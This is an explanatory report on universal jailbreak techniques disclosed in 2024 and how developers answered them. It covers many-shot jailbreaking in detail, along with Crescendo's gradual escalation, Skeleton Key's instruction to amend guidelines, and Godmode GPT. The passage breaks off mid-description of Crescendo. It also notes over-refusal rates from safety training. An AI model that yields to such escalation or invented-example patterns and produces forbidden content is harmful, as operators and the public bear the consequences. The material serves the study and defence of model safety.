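# Universal jailbreak techniques disclosed in 2024 and how AI developers responded

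## What a universal jailbreak is and how developers can block one

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content that its safety training or its operator's rules forbid. A universal jailbreak does this for many different forbidden requests with one prompt or procedure. In 2024 researchers, companies and hobbyists published several that worked against chat models from large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. One method filled the prompt with up to 256 invented conversations, and another only put the request in the past tense. Developers responded with further training, with filters and, in one case, by taking a product offline within hours. These responses differ from fixing a software bug, because a model's refusals do not come from a line of code that someone could correct.

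### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, without separating dangerous subjects from harmless ones. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. In the simplest form of refusal training, the developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and adds harmless prompts with ordinary answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of training data, with refusals for harmful queries and normal answers for everyday instructions and for XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that human raters or another model prefer.

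Training of this kind makes the tokens that open a refusal much more likely when a prompt resembles the harmful examples, and the size of the increase depends on how close the resemblance is. The effect extends to harmful prompts that were not among the examples, as intended, but also to harmless ones. In the training runs that *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses, the probability of refusing normal prompts rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases. Researchers call this over-refusal, and stricter defences usually cause it.

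The learned habit of refusing can also be shallow. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) examines two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose refusals mostly repeat an apology followed by a statement of inability. The experiment compared models learning to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed irrelevant sentence, or a safety response written for each prompt. Learning the fixed refusal looked much like learning the irrelevant sentence. The model had picked up a stock output without connecting it to what the prompt asked, and such outputs are easy to train in and easy for later fine-tuning to overwrite. The experiment does not settle whether larger commercial models tie their refusals more closely to content.

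The standard explanation of why refusals fail is still the one in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because a model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. When told to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, GPT-4 often went on to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, since refusals rarely follow such a phrase in ordinary writing. The effect disappeared when the required opening was "Hello!" The second cause, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers a broader range of text than safety training. Large models can read Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, but their safety training probably included few or no harmful requests in that form. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded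 against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on all 32 prompts drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, because the conflict is in the training objective.

### Fixed prompts, procedures and transfer

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a restricted prompt by submitting a modified version of it. A jailbreak is universal if the same modification works on many restricted prompts, a condition their definition does not include.

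The simplest universal jailbreak is a fixed text that the user pastes in unchanged, along with any request. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 and found 131 clusters of similar prompts. The prompt that gave the paper its title tells the model to play a character without restrictions. Other universal jailbreaks are procedures that the attacker, or a program, follows to write new words for each request.

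A jailbreak transfers if it works on models from different developers. This is separate from being universal, since a fixed prompt may make one model comply with every request but fail on all other models.

Two of the 2024 cases are fixed prompts. A hobbyist known as Pliny the Prompter posted one within hours of GPT-4o's launch on 13 May, and it worked by copy and paste until OpenAI patched it, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. Later that month, his Godmode GPT packaged such a prompt as a ready-made chatbot. The other, Skeleton Key, which Microsoft disclosed, tells the model to amend its guidelines, after which the user can ask for things directly. Four other techniques are procedures: past-tense rewriting, Crescendo (gradual escalation over several messages), Deceptive Delight (placing a forbidden topic among harmless ones) and Bad Likert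 Judge (having the model grade content on a scale). Many-shot jailbreaking falls between the two types, since its long block of invented exchanges can stay the same while the final question changes.

Most of these attacks also transferred between models. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that the technique worked on seven models from six companies in tests from April to May 2024. Crescendo's general procedure transferred better than its exact wording. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) took questions that had succeeded against other models and replayed them unchanged on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro. The replay succeeded at least 90% of the time on both models for one misinformation task, but almost never for two other tasks. Conversations written for the target model generally did better.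 Some replayed questions referred to replies that the new model had never given, so the results are a lower bound on how well the attack transfers.

A stricter definition of universality matters for later defences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) requires that a universal jailbreak reliably get past safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out highly detailed, specific harmful information. The threat it considers is a non-expert who needs help with every step of a long technical process and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A prompt that yields vague answers to many questions is universal in the looser sense but does not meet this definition.

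### Where a developer can act

Refusal training changes the model itself, so its effect holds wherever the model runs, including inside other companies' products. It leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining in place, and it covers new phrasings only to the extent that they resemble the training examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that after Anthropic fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot attacks, the attack still worked when it included more invented exchanges. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave its o3 model refusal training but used "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking, which focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on whether to accept or refuse the request.

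An operator can also write rules into the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives separately from the user's text. This is easy and takes effect immediately, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the rules hold only as far as the model gives them priority over the user's text. Skeleton Key attacks that priority by asking the model to amend its rules. GPT-4 resisted when the request came from the user but complied when it was in the system message, which Microsoft took as evidence that OpenAI's separation of system messages from user text was working.

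An input filter is a separate classifier that screens prompts before the model receives them and can block or alter them. In one case, Anthropic cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2% by classifying and modifying prompts. The filter does not make the model itself less vulnerable, so the attack still works for anyone who reaches the model by an unfiltered route. Input filters also depend on the prompt looking suspicious, but each message in a Crescendo conversation can look harmless.

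An output filter screens the answer, so the trick that produced it matters less. In the Crescendo tests on Google's Gemini chat service, the model complied with two tasks, but a filter then withheld the text. Russinovich and colleagues confirmed this by running the same model through its programming interface (API) without the filter. They also note that misinformation is hard for a classifier to recognise and that swapping letters for symbols can hide a word from it. Developers later built much broader trained classifiers to screen both prompts and answers.

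Removing an account or a product takes away one convenient point of access but leaves the model, the filters and the prompt unchanged. OpenAI's January 2024 rules for custom GPTs (chatbots that users configure and share on its site) provided for warnings, sharing restrictions and exclusion from its store (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). Godmode GPT lasted a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), and BGR reported that OpenAI said it had acted over a policy violation. Anyone who had saved the underlying text still had it. Some companies use a separate monitoring system to look for repeated misuse, which gives them a basis for acting against accounts.

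The bluntest measure is to limit the interface. Anthropic notes that a short enough context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) would prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but it would also make the model less useful to everyone with a long document. Crescendo's testers used the edit button in ChatGPT and Gemini to withdraw a question that the model had refused and try another, so removing that button would have slowed them down. A service with no memory of earlier messages would resist the attack better still, but users couldn't hold a conversation with it. Such limits remove the conditions an attack needs without changing the model's tendencies.

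### Counting successes

Researchers usually report a jailbreak's strength as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed. A judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether each answer counts as a success. The ASR can be measured per attempt or per request. Suppose a tester tries each of 50 forbidden requests ten times, and 200 of the 500 attempts succeed. The ASR per attempt is 40%. The ASR per request is the share of requests that succeed at least once. If every attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, the chance that all ten attempts at a request fail is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. About 99.4% of the requests, nearly all 50, would then be expected to succeed at least once. In general, with a chance *p* per attempt and *K* attempts per request, the expected ASR per request is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

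The gap shrinks when some requests are much harder than others. If 20 of the 50 requests succeeded every time and the other 30 never did, both figures would be 40%. Real results lie in between. Russinovich and colleagues ran several attacks on GPT-4 with 50 tasks and ten runs each. PAIR, an automated method in which one model rewrites prompts to attack another, averaged 40% per attempt and broke 76% of the tasks at least once. Crescendo averaged 56.2% and broke 98%. On Gemini-Pro, it averaged 82.6% and broke 100%.

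The success rate per attempt better indicates how much effort a jailbreak takes, while the chance of at least one success in many attempts matters to an attacker who can retry freely. Both figures are valid, but comparing one study's per-attempt rate with another's rate over many attempts is misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and its rival 31%, when the higher-scoring attack had 392 sampled answers per request and the other had one. At 392 samples, a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. The researchers also asked Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful questions without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a very random sampling setting, and the judge recorded at least one success on 83% of them. Many published jailbreaks had scored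 below 60% on that model.

The judge also introduces error. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports success rates of 60% and 46% because its mistakes lean towards "harmful" on one model and "harmless" on the other. Judges also use different definitions of success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, accurate or not, whereas Sharma and colleagues compared the answer's detail with what an unprotected model would give. Some test questions are not harmful at all. The 160 included requests for tips on adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy would forbid.

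A falling ASR over time needs the same care. A fixed retest runs the originally published attack, unchanged, on a later model. A low score shows that this version of the attack no longer works on that model, perhaps because the developer trained against the same prompts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the method in response to the defence, for example by rewording a blocked prompt or allowing more attempts. Fixed retests are easy to run and compare across models, but they can make a defence look stronger than it is against someone who keeps trying. A claim that a developer has blocked a whole technique should be supported by adaptive testing.

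### Telling vendors first

Security researchers commonly tell a vendor about a flaw before they publish it, and several people who find jailbreaks now do the same. Wei and colleagues sent early results to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 and left the exact prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper. Anthropic briefed rival developers on many-shot jailbreaking before its post of 2 April 2024, and Microsoft did the same for Skeleton Key. The fullest account is of Crescendo, which Russinovich and colleagues reported to OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. They then waited three months before publishing. No company complained or asked for more time, and one worked with the researchers to improve its filters.

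Advance notice of a jailbreak gives a vendor time to add a filter or adjust training, but it doesn't allow a complete repair, for the reasons above. Notice is also voluntary, and someone can post a jailbreak prompt on X the afternoon a model launches without warning the developer. Public coordinators have since become involved. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports of software flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a vulnerability note on jailbreaks that affected several companies' services.

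The 2024 disclosures were many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo in April, Godmode GPT in May, Skeleton Key in June, past-tense rewriting in July, Deceptive Delight in October, and Bad Likert Judge in December.

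## Many-shot jailbreaking

A many-shot jailbreak is a long prompt containing many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's real question. A safety-trained model usually still refuses that question after a handful of these exchanges, but often answers it after a few hundred. The attack became practical during 2023, as context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to a million or more. Researchers had already tried versions with a few examples. Anthropic's paper, whose first author is Cem Anil, extended them to hundreds and fitted a formula to the results. The formula distinguishes fixes that only force the attacker to write a longer prompt from fixes that would stop the attack at any length.

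### How examples in a prompt steer a model

Language models pick up patterns from the text in their prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains fifty questions about cooking, each with an answer in rhyme, and then a question about gardening. The model will probably answer in rhyme, although nobody asked it to. It predicts each word from all the text so far, and fifty rhymed answers make another one likely.

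Many-shot jailbreaking puts invented exchanges in the prompt in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. These exchanges make the model more likely to answer a harmful question despite its refusal training, and each further exchange strengthens the effect. The attacker doesn't have to give the model a character or tell it to ignore its rules. In the plain form of the attack, the invented replies carry the same speaker labels as a real conversation, so the model processes them much like its own earlier turns. This form required API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history.

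To connect the attack with in-context learning, Anthropic gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 six ordinary tests unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. As the number of worked examples grew, the model's predictions improved along the same kind of curve as the jailbreak. If the same mechanism produces both, weakening the jailbreak may also weaken in-context learning, which users rely on whenever they show a model samples of what they want. The matching curves are indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce curves of the same shape.

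A toy model in the paper's appendix shows that a simple mechanism can produce such a curve. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) collects a vector from each of *n* examples and passes on the average. As *n* grows, the average approaches a long-run value, with random deviations that shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. Anthropic expanded the probability of a successful attack around that value. The first-order term averages to zero, and the second-order term depends on the squared deviations, which shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. The gap between the expected success rate and its limit therefore shrinks at the same rate. The toy model can be only part of the explanation, because it always produces an exponent of 1, while the exponents Anthropic measured on real models varied with model size.

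Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the effect in the internal states of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded each model's state at the end of a fixed harmful question and compared it with its states on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one invented exchange before the question, the state lay among those for harmful prompts. It moved steadily toward those for harmless prompts with two, four and eight exchanges, and lay among them with sixteen. Chen and colleagues interpret this drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which each example shifts the model's effective weights roughly as a training step on it would. Their derivation is an approximation that assumes small steps and averages the examples' effects. An average of similar shifts stays about the same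 size however many there are, so the formula does not by itself explain why a longer prompt moves the model further.

Drifting to the harmless side does not guarantee an answer either. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested the ordinary many-shot attack on the same two models, alongside a stronger one. With sixteen exchanges and three tries per request, the ordinary attack worked on 16% of the 520 harmful requests in the public AdvBench set for Llama and 7% for Qwen. The two studies used different questions and examples, but the low rates suggest that the drift is only part of what makes a model comply.

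### Results on Claude 2.0 and four other models

Anthropic ran most of its experiments on Claude 2.0. For the main test, a model without harmlessness training wrote questions in four categories that break large developers' usage policies. The researchers gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it judge the answers as well. Its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 answers. The success rates below are per attempt.

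| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The attack barely worked with eight shots, but its success rate rose in every category as Anthropic added more. Anthropic tested up to 256 shots across its experiments, and in this one it lengthened the prompts to nearly 70,000 tokens without seeing the success rate level off. The discriminatory category came closest to leveling off, gaining only three points between 128 and 205 shots. Someone who tested Claude 2.0 with only eight examples would have concluded that it resisted the technique.

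Other behaviours required fewer examples. Anthropic took 568 harmless questions from users and showed Claude 2.0 examples in which the assistant replied with insults. About eight examples were enough to make more than half of the model's own replies insulting, and 256 raised the rate above 90%. The number of shots an attack needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour.

The evidence that the attack works across developers comes from a narrower test, which used yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. The researchers ran it on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and around 128 shots made all five give the undesirable answer nearly every time. They left out Google's models because Google did not provide the probability readings that the main analysis needed. Answering "yes" to a statement about manipulating people is a much smaller failure than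 writing usable instructions for a crime, so the result shows that all five models follow the pattern, but not how much dangerous help each would give.

A separate group within the Anthropic team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, it succeeded on 31% of 200 requests against Claude 2.0. PAIR, the most successful earlier automated attack in HarmBench's records, had reached 2%. The group judged the answers with GPT-4 instead of HarmBench's own classifier. Where the two disagreed, GPT-4 was less likely to label the answer harmful, so the change of judge probably doesn't explain the gap. Microsoft's researchers also used many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline in their tests of Crescendo.

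Many-shot jailbreaking can work even when none of the examples cover the topic of the final request, so attackers may not need to write examples containing the dangerous knowledge they lack. Anthropic tested this by asking deception questions after examples from other categories. Examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. In most other categories, leaving out the target topic made the attack somewhat less effective, but the success rate still rose with the number of examples. Anthropic inferred that one sufficiently long and varied set of examples might work for almost any request, which would make it a universal jailbreak.

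Anthropic compared versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes and found that larger ones generally learned from the examples faster, so they needed fewer shots. However, for an older family of models on two harmless benchmarks, the researchers could fit the data by assuming that models of every size learned at the same speed. Learning quickly from examples is useful in ordinary work, but if the general tendency holds, it also makes the models that could do the most harm easier to jailbreak this way.

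Changing the speaker labels did not stop the attack. The researchers replaced the labels for user and assistant with "banana" and "orange" in harmless conversations, and within a few exchanges the model's internal representation of each new label came to resemble that of the role it stood for. A defence that looks only for the standard labels would miss some attacks. Combining many-shot jailbreaking with another published jailbreak raised the success rate at every prompt length, so the attacker needed fewer examples.

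### The power law

Success rates say little about slow change when nearly every attempt fails. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer is minus the logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, it is 0 if the model is certain to give the answer, about 0.7 if the probability is one half and about 4.6 if it is 1%. A lower NLL means a more effective attack. On every task in the main tests, the average NLL followed the same formula:

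NLL = *C*·*n*^(−*α*) + *K*

- *n* is the number of shots in the prompt.
- *C* sets the starting height of the curve. If *K* is zero, *C* is the NLL with a single shot.
- *α* is the exponent, which sets how fast the NLL falls as shots accumulate. Doubling *n* multiplies the first term by 2^(−*α*).
- *K* is the floor that the NLL approaches when *n* becomes very large.

When *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log *C* − *α* log *n*. This is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept log *C* and slope −*α*. The paper therefore discusses defences by whether they change the intercept or the slope.

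Suppose that the attack begins to work reliably once the NLL falls to some threshold *τ*. Still with *K* at zero, the number of shots it needs, *n\**, follows in two steps. Setting *C*·*n*^(−*α*) equal to *τ* gives *n*^*α* = *C*/*τ*, and therefore

*n\** = (*C*/*τ*)^(1/*α*)

If *K* is between zero and *τ*, the first term has to fall to *τ* − *K* instead, so *n\** = (*C*/(*τ* − *K*))^(1/*α*). If *K* is at least *τ*, no number of shots is enough. The following values are invented to show the effect of each parameter, with *τ* fixed at 1.

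| *C* | *α* | *K* | Shots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | no number is enough |

Doubling *C* multiplies the required shots by 2^(1/*α*), which is four when *α* is 0.5. That is an obstacle if the context window is short. Anthropic's longest harmful-request prompts used nearly 70,000 tokens for about 200 shots, or roughly 300 tokens per shot. At that length, 1,600 shots take about 480,000 tokens, which fit in a million-token window. If the window grows 250-fold, from 4,000 tokens to a million, *C* has to rise by a factor of √250, or nearly 16, to keep the attack equally out of reach when *α* is 0.5. Combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower *C* again. In the table's example, if a defence doubles *C* and a second jailbreak halves it, the attacker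 again needs only 100 shots.

Lowering *α*, by contrast, makes the required number of shots grow without limit as *α* approaches zero. When *α* is zero, extra examples have no effect. The required number also grows without limit as *K* rises to the threshold. Either change could stop the attack at any length, and a developer with a long context window needs one of them or a defence outside the model.

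The formula has limits as a forecasting tool. It describes the probability of particular harmful answers that the researchers wrote in advance, while an attacker would accept any harmful answer. The NLL of a whole answer also grows with its length, because the model must produce every token of it, so no single value of *τ* applies to all requests. Finally, a straight line fits less well when there are few shots. For some tests, Anthropic preferred a version that levels off there, replacing *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*_c, where *n*_c is another fitted constant.

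### Training moved the intercept and not the slope

Anthropic first checked whether scaling up ordinary safety training would solve the problem. The researchers measured the curve at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which used general conversations meant to make the model helpful and harmless. Both kinds of training raised the intercept, so the model became less likely to misbehave when the prompt contained no examples. The slope did not flatten, so each further example still helped the attacker about as much as before.

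The researchers then trained the model directly against the attack. In the supervised version, they paired many-shot prompts of up to ten shots with harmless answers. Some of these prompts contained harmless or mixed examples, so that the model would learn to behave well whatever came before the question. The test prompts had up to 30 shots. Again the intercept rose, but the slope did not change. After enough training, examples of good behaviour in the prompt stopped making any difference, because the model already gave good answers without them. Training had improved the model's default behaviour, but harmful examples could still lead it to give harmful answers.

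Reinforcement learning gave similar results. On a smaller version of Claude 2.0, the researchers replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot attacks of up to ten shots and penalised harmful answers. The intercept rose, but the exponent did not change. Devoting up to half of the training prompts to such attacks made no qualitative difference. The floor *K* did not change significantly during supervised or reinforcement learning either.

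Anthropic said a higher intercept might be enough for a deployed model with a limited context window, but doubted this would last because attackers can combine jailbreaks to lower the intercept. It also did not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could flatten the slope. Its own search for such a method was limited, because it trained on ten shots and tested on 30, while the strongest attacks used hundreds.

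### Warnings around the prompt

The researchers had more success when they changed the prompt before the model received it. One defence placed twenty harmful questions, each with a refusal that Claude 2.0 had given, before the incoming text. Another added an opening paragraph warning the model that the question might be a trick and telling it that it could refuse, followed by a short reminder at the end of the prompt. Against a 205-shot attack, the refusal examples cut the success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warnings cut it to 2%. The warnings also kept the rate low for shorter attacks.

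The paper gives two accounts of which questions this test used. The main text says they came from the deception category, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The starting figure of 61% fits the appendix better, since in the earlier test at 205 shots the attack succeeded on about 73% of deception questions and 59% on average across the four categories.

An attacker can supply many more examples than the defence's twenty refusals, and Anthropic considered it impractical to lengthen the defence to match. The warnings stay the same length however long the attack is, but they may make the model refuse more harmless requests, an effect Anthropic left to future work to measure. The 2% attack success rate also comes from standard attack prompts, not ones adapted to the defence.

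Similar defences did much worse on another model. Ma and colleagues tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 requests, counting an attack as successful if any of three tries worked. A safety reminder in the system message cut the ordinary attack's success rate from 2% to 0% at eight shots and from 48% to 42% at 64 shots. At 128 shots the rate rose from 42% to 44%, a difference of one request. With refusal examples in front of the prompt, the rate was 48% at 64 shots and 46% at 128. A filter that looks for improbable strings of text had no effect, because the invented exchanges read like normal conversation.

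The position of the added text may explain part of the difference. Both failed defences put all of it before the invented exchanges, whereas Anthropic put warnings before and after them. Chen and colleagues placed a single fixed refusal example after the attacker's question and report that this substantially reduced the success of many-shot and related attacks on two open models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. They attribute this to the concentrated effect of an explicit refusal on a model that has already learned to refuse. A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to text near the end of a prompt. Anthropic did not test its opening and closing warnings separately, so its result can't show which explanation is right.

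### What Anthropic said it deployed

The 2% figure is a laboratory result, and Anthropic did not present it as the success rate on its products. In its post on the attack, Anthropic said it had put some mitigations in place on its systems and was working on others, but did not name them. It was still studying how prompt-based defences affected the usefulness of its models, including the new Claude 3 family.

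The post groups the 2% result with methods that classify and modify prompts. In the paper's test, however, the same warnings surrounded every prompt, with no classifier involved. A deployed version could use a classifier to add the warnings only to suspicious prompts. Ordinary users would then seldom notice the defence, but any attack the classifier missed would reach the model unaltered. Anthropic did not say which arrangement, if either, it used.

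The company also explained why it published the attack before it had a complete fix. The technique was simple, short versions were already public, and the company thought others would soon find the long version. It judged that models did not yet pose catastrophic risks and preferred to work on the problem before stronger models arrived. Its private briefing for other developers covered the results on defences as well as the attack, so competitors could try the warning text without discovering it themselves.

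### Flattening the slope on a small model

A year later, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reported the change in slope that Anthropic had failed to get. Nina Panickssery had also co-written Anthropic's paper. The new study combined two defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The first, input sanitization, deletes any special labels in the user's text that separate user and assistant turns, so an attacker has to imitate them with ordinary text. The second is fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of these attacks used the real labels and half used made-up ones. The other examples were normal conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

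Ackerman and Panickssery tested the result on four collections of attacks, three with harmful questions and one with insults. On each, they measured the NLL at up to 48 shots and asked two other models to judge the answers to the longest prompts. Before fine-tuning, with the real labels in place, 3% to 4% of the replies in the insult test were appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% afterwards. On the first set of harmful questions, the appropriate share rose from about 55% to 98%. Sanitization alone brought all three harmful-question sets to 99% or 100%, but many insults remained. On three of the four sets, fine-tuning stopped the NLL from falling as shots were added, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker.

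On the remaining set the slope was shallower but still negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated from it that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 shots, or about 32,000 tokens. They say this is four times the model's context window, which they put at 8,192 tokens, but Ma and colleagues report that the same model can handle up to 128,000. If that figure is right, the model can accept prompts well beyond the projected failure point, and the experiment did not test prompts long enough to reach it.

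Fine-tuning did little harm to the model's other abilities. It reduced over-refusal on a standard test and left the model's score essentially unchanged on a pattern-learning puzzle that depends entirely on examples in the prompt. This is evidence, though from only one small model and one puzzle, that a developer can suppress many-shot jailbreaking without damaging in-context learning. In long harmless conversations, however, the judges more often preferred the original model's replies, by 53% to 22% with one judge and 53% to 18% with the other. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style that a larger and more varied training set might prevent.

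Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their disagreement with Anthropic to their use of made-up labels in training, which they think helped the model generalize. Prompt length is another possible explanation. Anthropic trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots for harmful questions and 65 for insults, so their 48-shot test stayed within the range of the training data. A model may learn to resist attacks of familiar length and still yield to much longer ones, which is the failure Anthropic described. Ackerman and Panickssery respond that the slope did not change in Anthropic's tests as attacks grew into the hundreds of shots, and that developers could train on longer attacks if necessary. The fine-tuned model would still need to be tested at several hundred shots.

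The sanitization result may also depend on the model being small. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization worked partly because Llama-3.1-8B struggled to recognise made-up labels as a conversation. Anthropic's experiment with fruit names suggests that larger models do this quickly, so stripping the real labels would probably protect them less.

### A stronger attack on newer open models

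Meta trained its Llama 3 models against many-shot jailbreaking. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning them on safe replies that follow unsafe examples effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks. However, in independent tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the 3.1 series, Ma and colleagues found that the ordinary attack with 64 shots worked on 45% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.6% when they made the requests directly.

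A stronger attack, PANDAS, raised the success rate at 64 shots from 45% to 74% on AdvBench and from 43% to 64% on HarmBench. A request counted as a success if any of three tries worked. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the AdvBench rates would correspond to about 18% and 36% per try. Even the lower figures show that the vulnerability remained after Meta's training, although they don't show how much more vulnerable the model would have been without it.

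The improvement varied between models. At 64 shots on AdvBench, PANDAS raised the success rate from 51% to 99% on OpenChat-3.6-8B, but only from 36% to 41% on GLM-4-9B. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the result depended heavily on the judge. At 64 shots, a model trained to recognise harmful content judged 13% of PANDAS attacks successful, while a simple check for refusal phrases judged 81% successful. When the researchers read the answers, they found that Qwen often wrote something harmless and loosely related to the request instead of openly refusing, which the phrase check had counted as a success.

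On Llama-3.1-8B, both the ordinary attack and PANDAS peaked at 64 shots and did worse at 128, whereas Anthropic saw success rates climb steadily as shots increased on Claude 2.0. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models may lose track of very long prompts, or that the developer's safety training may have concentrated on attacks of particular lengths and left others less well covered. If the second explanation is right, a developer who tests only at one long setting could miss the length at which the model is weakest. Ma and colleagues did not run an experiment to distinguish the two.

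## Crescendo: gradual escalation over several turns

Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak, spread over several messages in one conversation. The user starts with a general, harmless question related to a forbidden topic. Each later message refers to the model's last answer and asks for a little more, until the model writes something it would have refused if asked directly. Microsoft researchers Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described the technique in April 2024, the same month as Anthropic's paper on many-shot jailbreaking. Both attacks fill the model's context with text that makes compliance more likely. A many-shot attacker writes that text in advance, as invented replies that openly break the rules, whereas in Crescendo the model writes most of it and the user's messages would look normal in an ordinary chat.

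### How mild requests add up

Suppose the operator of a book-club assistant forbids it to reveal how a mystery novel ends. If a reader asks who the murderer is, the assistant refuses. Another reader asks about the novel's themes, and the assistant lists guilt, class and loyalty. The reader asks how the first theme affects each character, then asks for more about the last character listed, and finally asks for that part as a short newspaper article. None of the reader's messages mentions a murder or an ending. But by the last request, the assistant has already written most of the plot, and the reader is only asking for it in another form.

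The conversations that Russinovich and colleagues ran all escalated gradually. They compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They attribute the attack's success to language models' tendency to follow patterns and pay close attention to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. The attack needs no access to the model's weights and no unusual strings of characters, so anyone with a chat window can try it.

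An input filter that reads one message at a time has little evidence of an attack. A message asking for more about the last item on a list contains no forbidden subject, because the subject is in the model's reply. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of the paths such conversations take, describes this as the premise of the attack. The attacker can also remove refused questions from the conversation by editing them or starting a new chat. A filter that later reads the history finds only questions the model answered, unless the operator keeps a separate log of the deleted ones.

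Russinovich and colleagues first carried out the attack by hand. They tried ten tasks, ranging from profanity to instructions for illegal activities, on seven chat systems and models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts per task. The models complied in 69 of the 70 task-and-model combinations, although Google's output filter withheld the text in two of those. The exception was a drug-related task on Gemini Ultra. These results show what a skilled person can achieve in a few tries, but they are weak evidence of how often a given conversation succeeds. Once ChatGPT or Gemini had written the forbidden text, the researchers could also get it to draw accompanying pictures that it would have refused to draw if asked directly.

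### Which turns do the work

To find out what the earlier messages contribute, the researchers took a short attack with a mild goal and left parts of it out. The goal was a paragraph containing a particular swear word, and the target was Meta's LLaMA-2 70b, an open model whose output probabilities anyone can read. The full attack has three messages:

- A asks for a short history of English profanity.
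- B asks for a short history of the swear word, which it names by its usual euphemism.
- C asks for a paragraph "using it".

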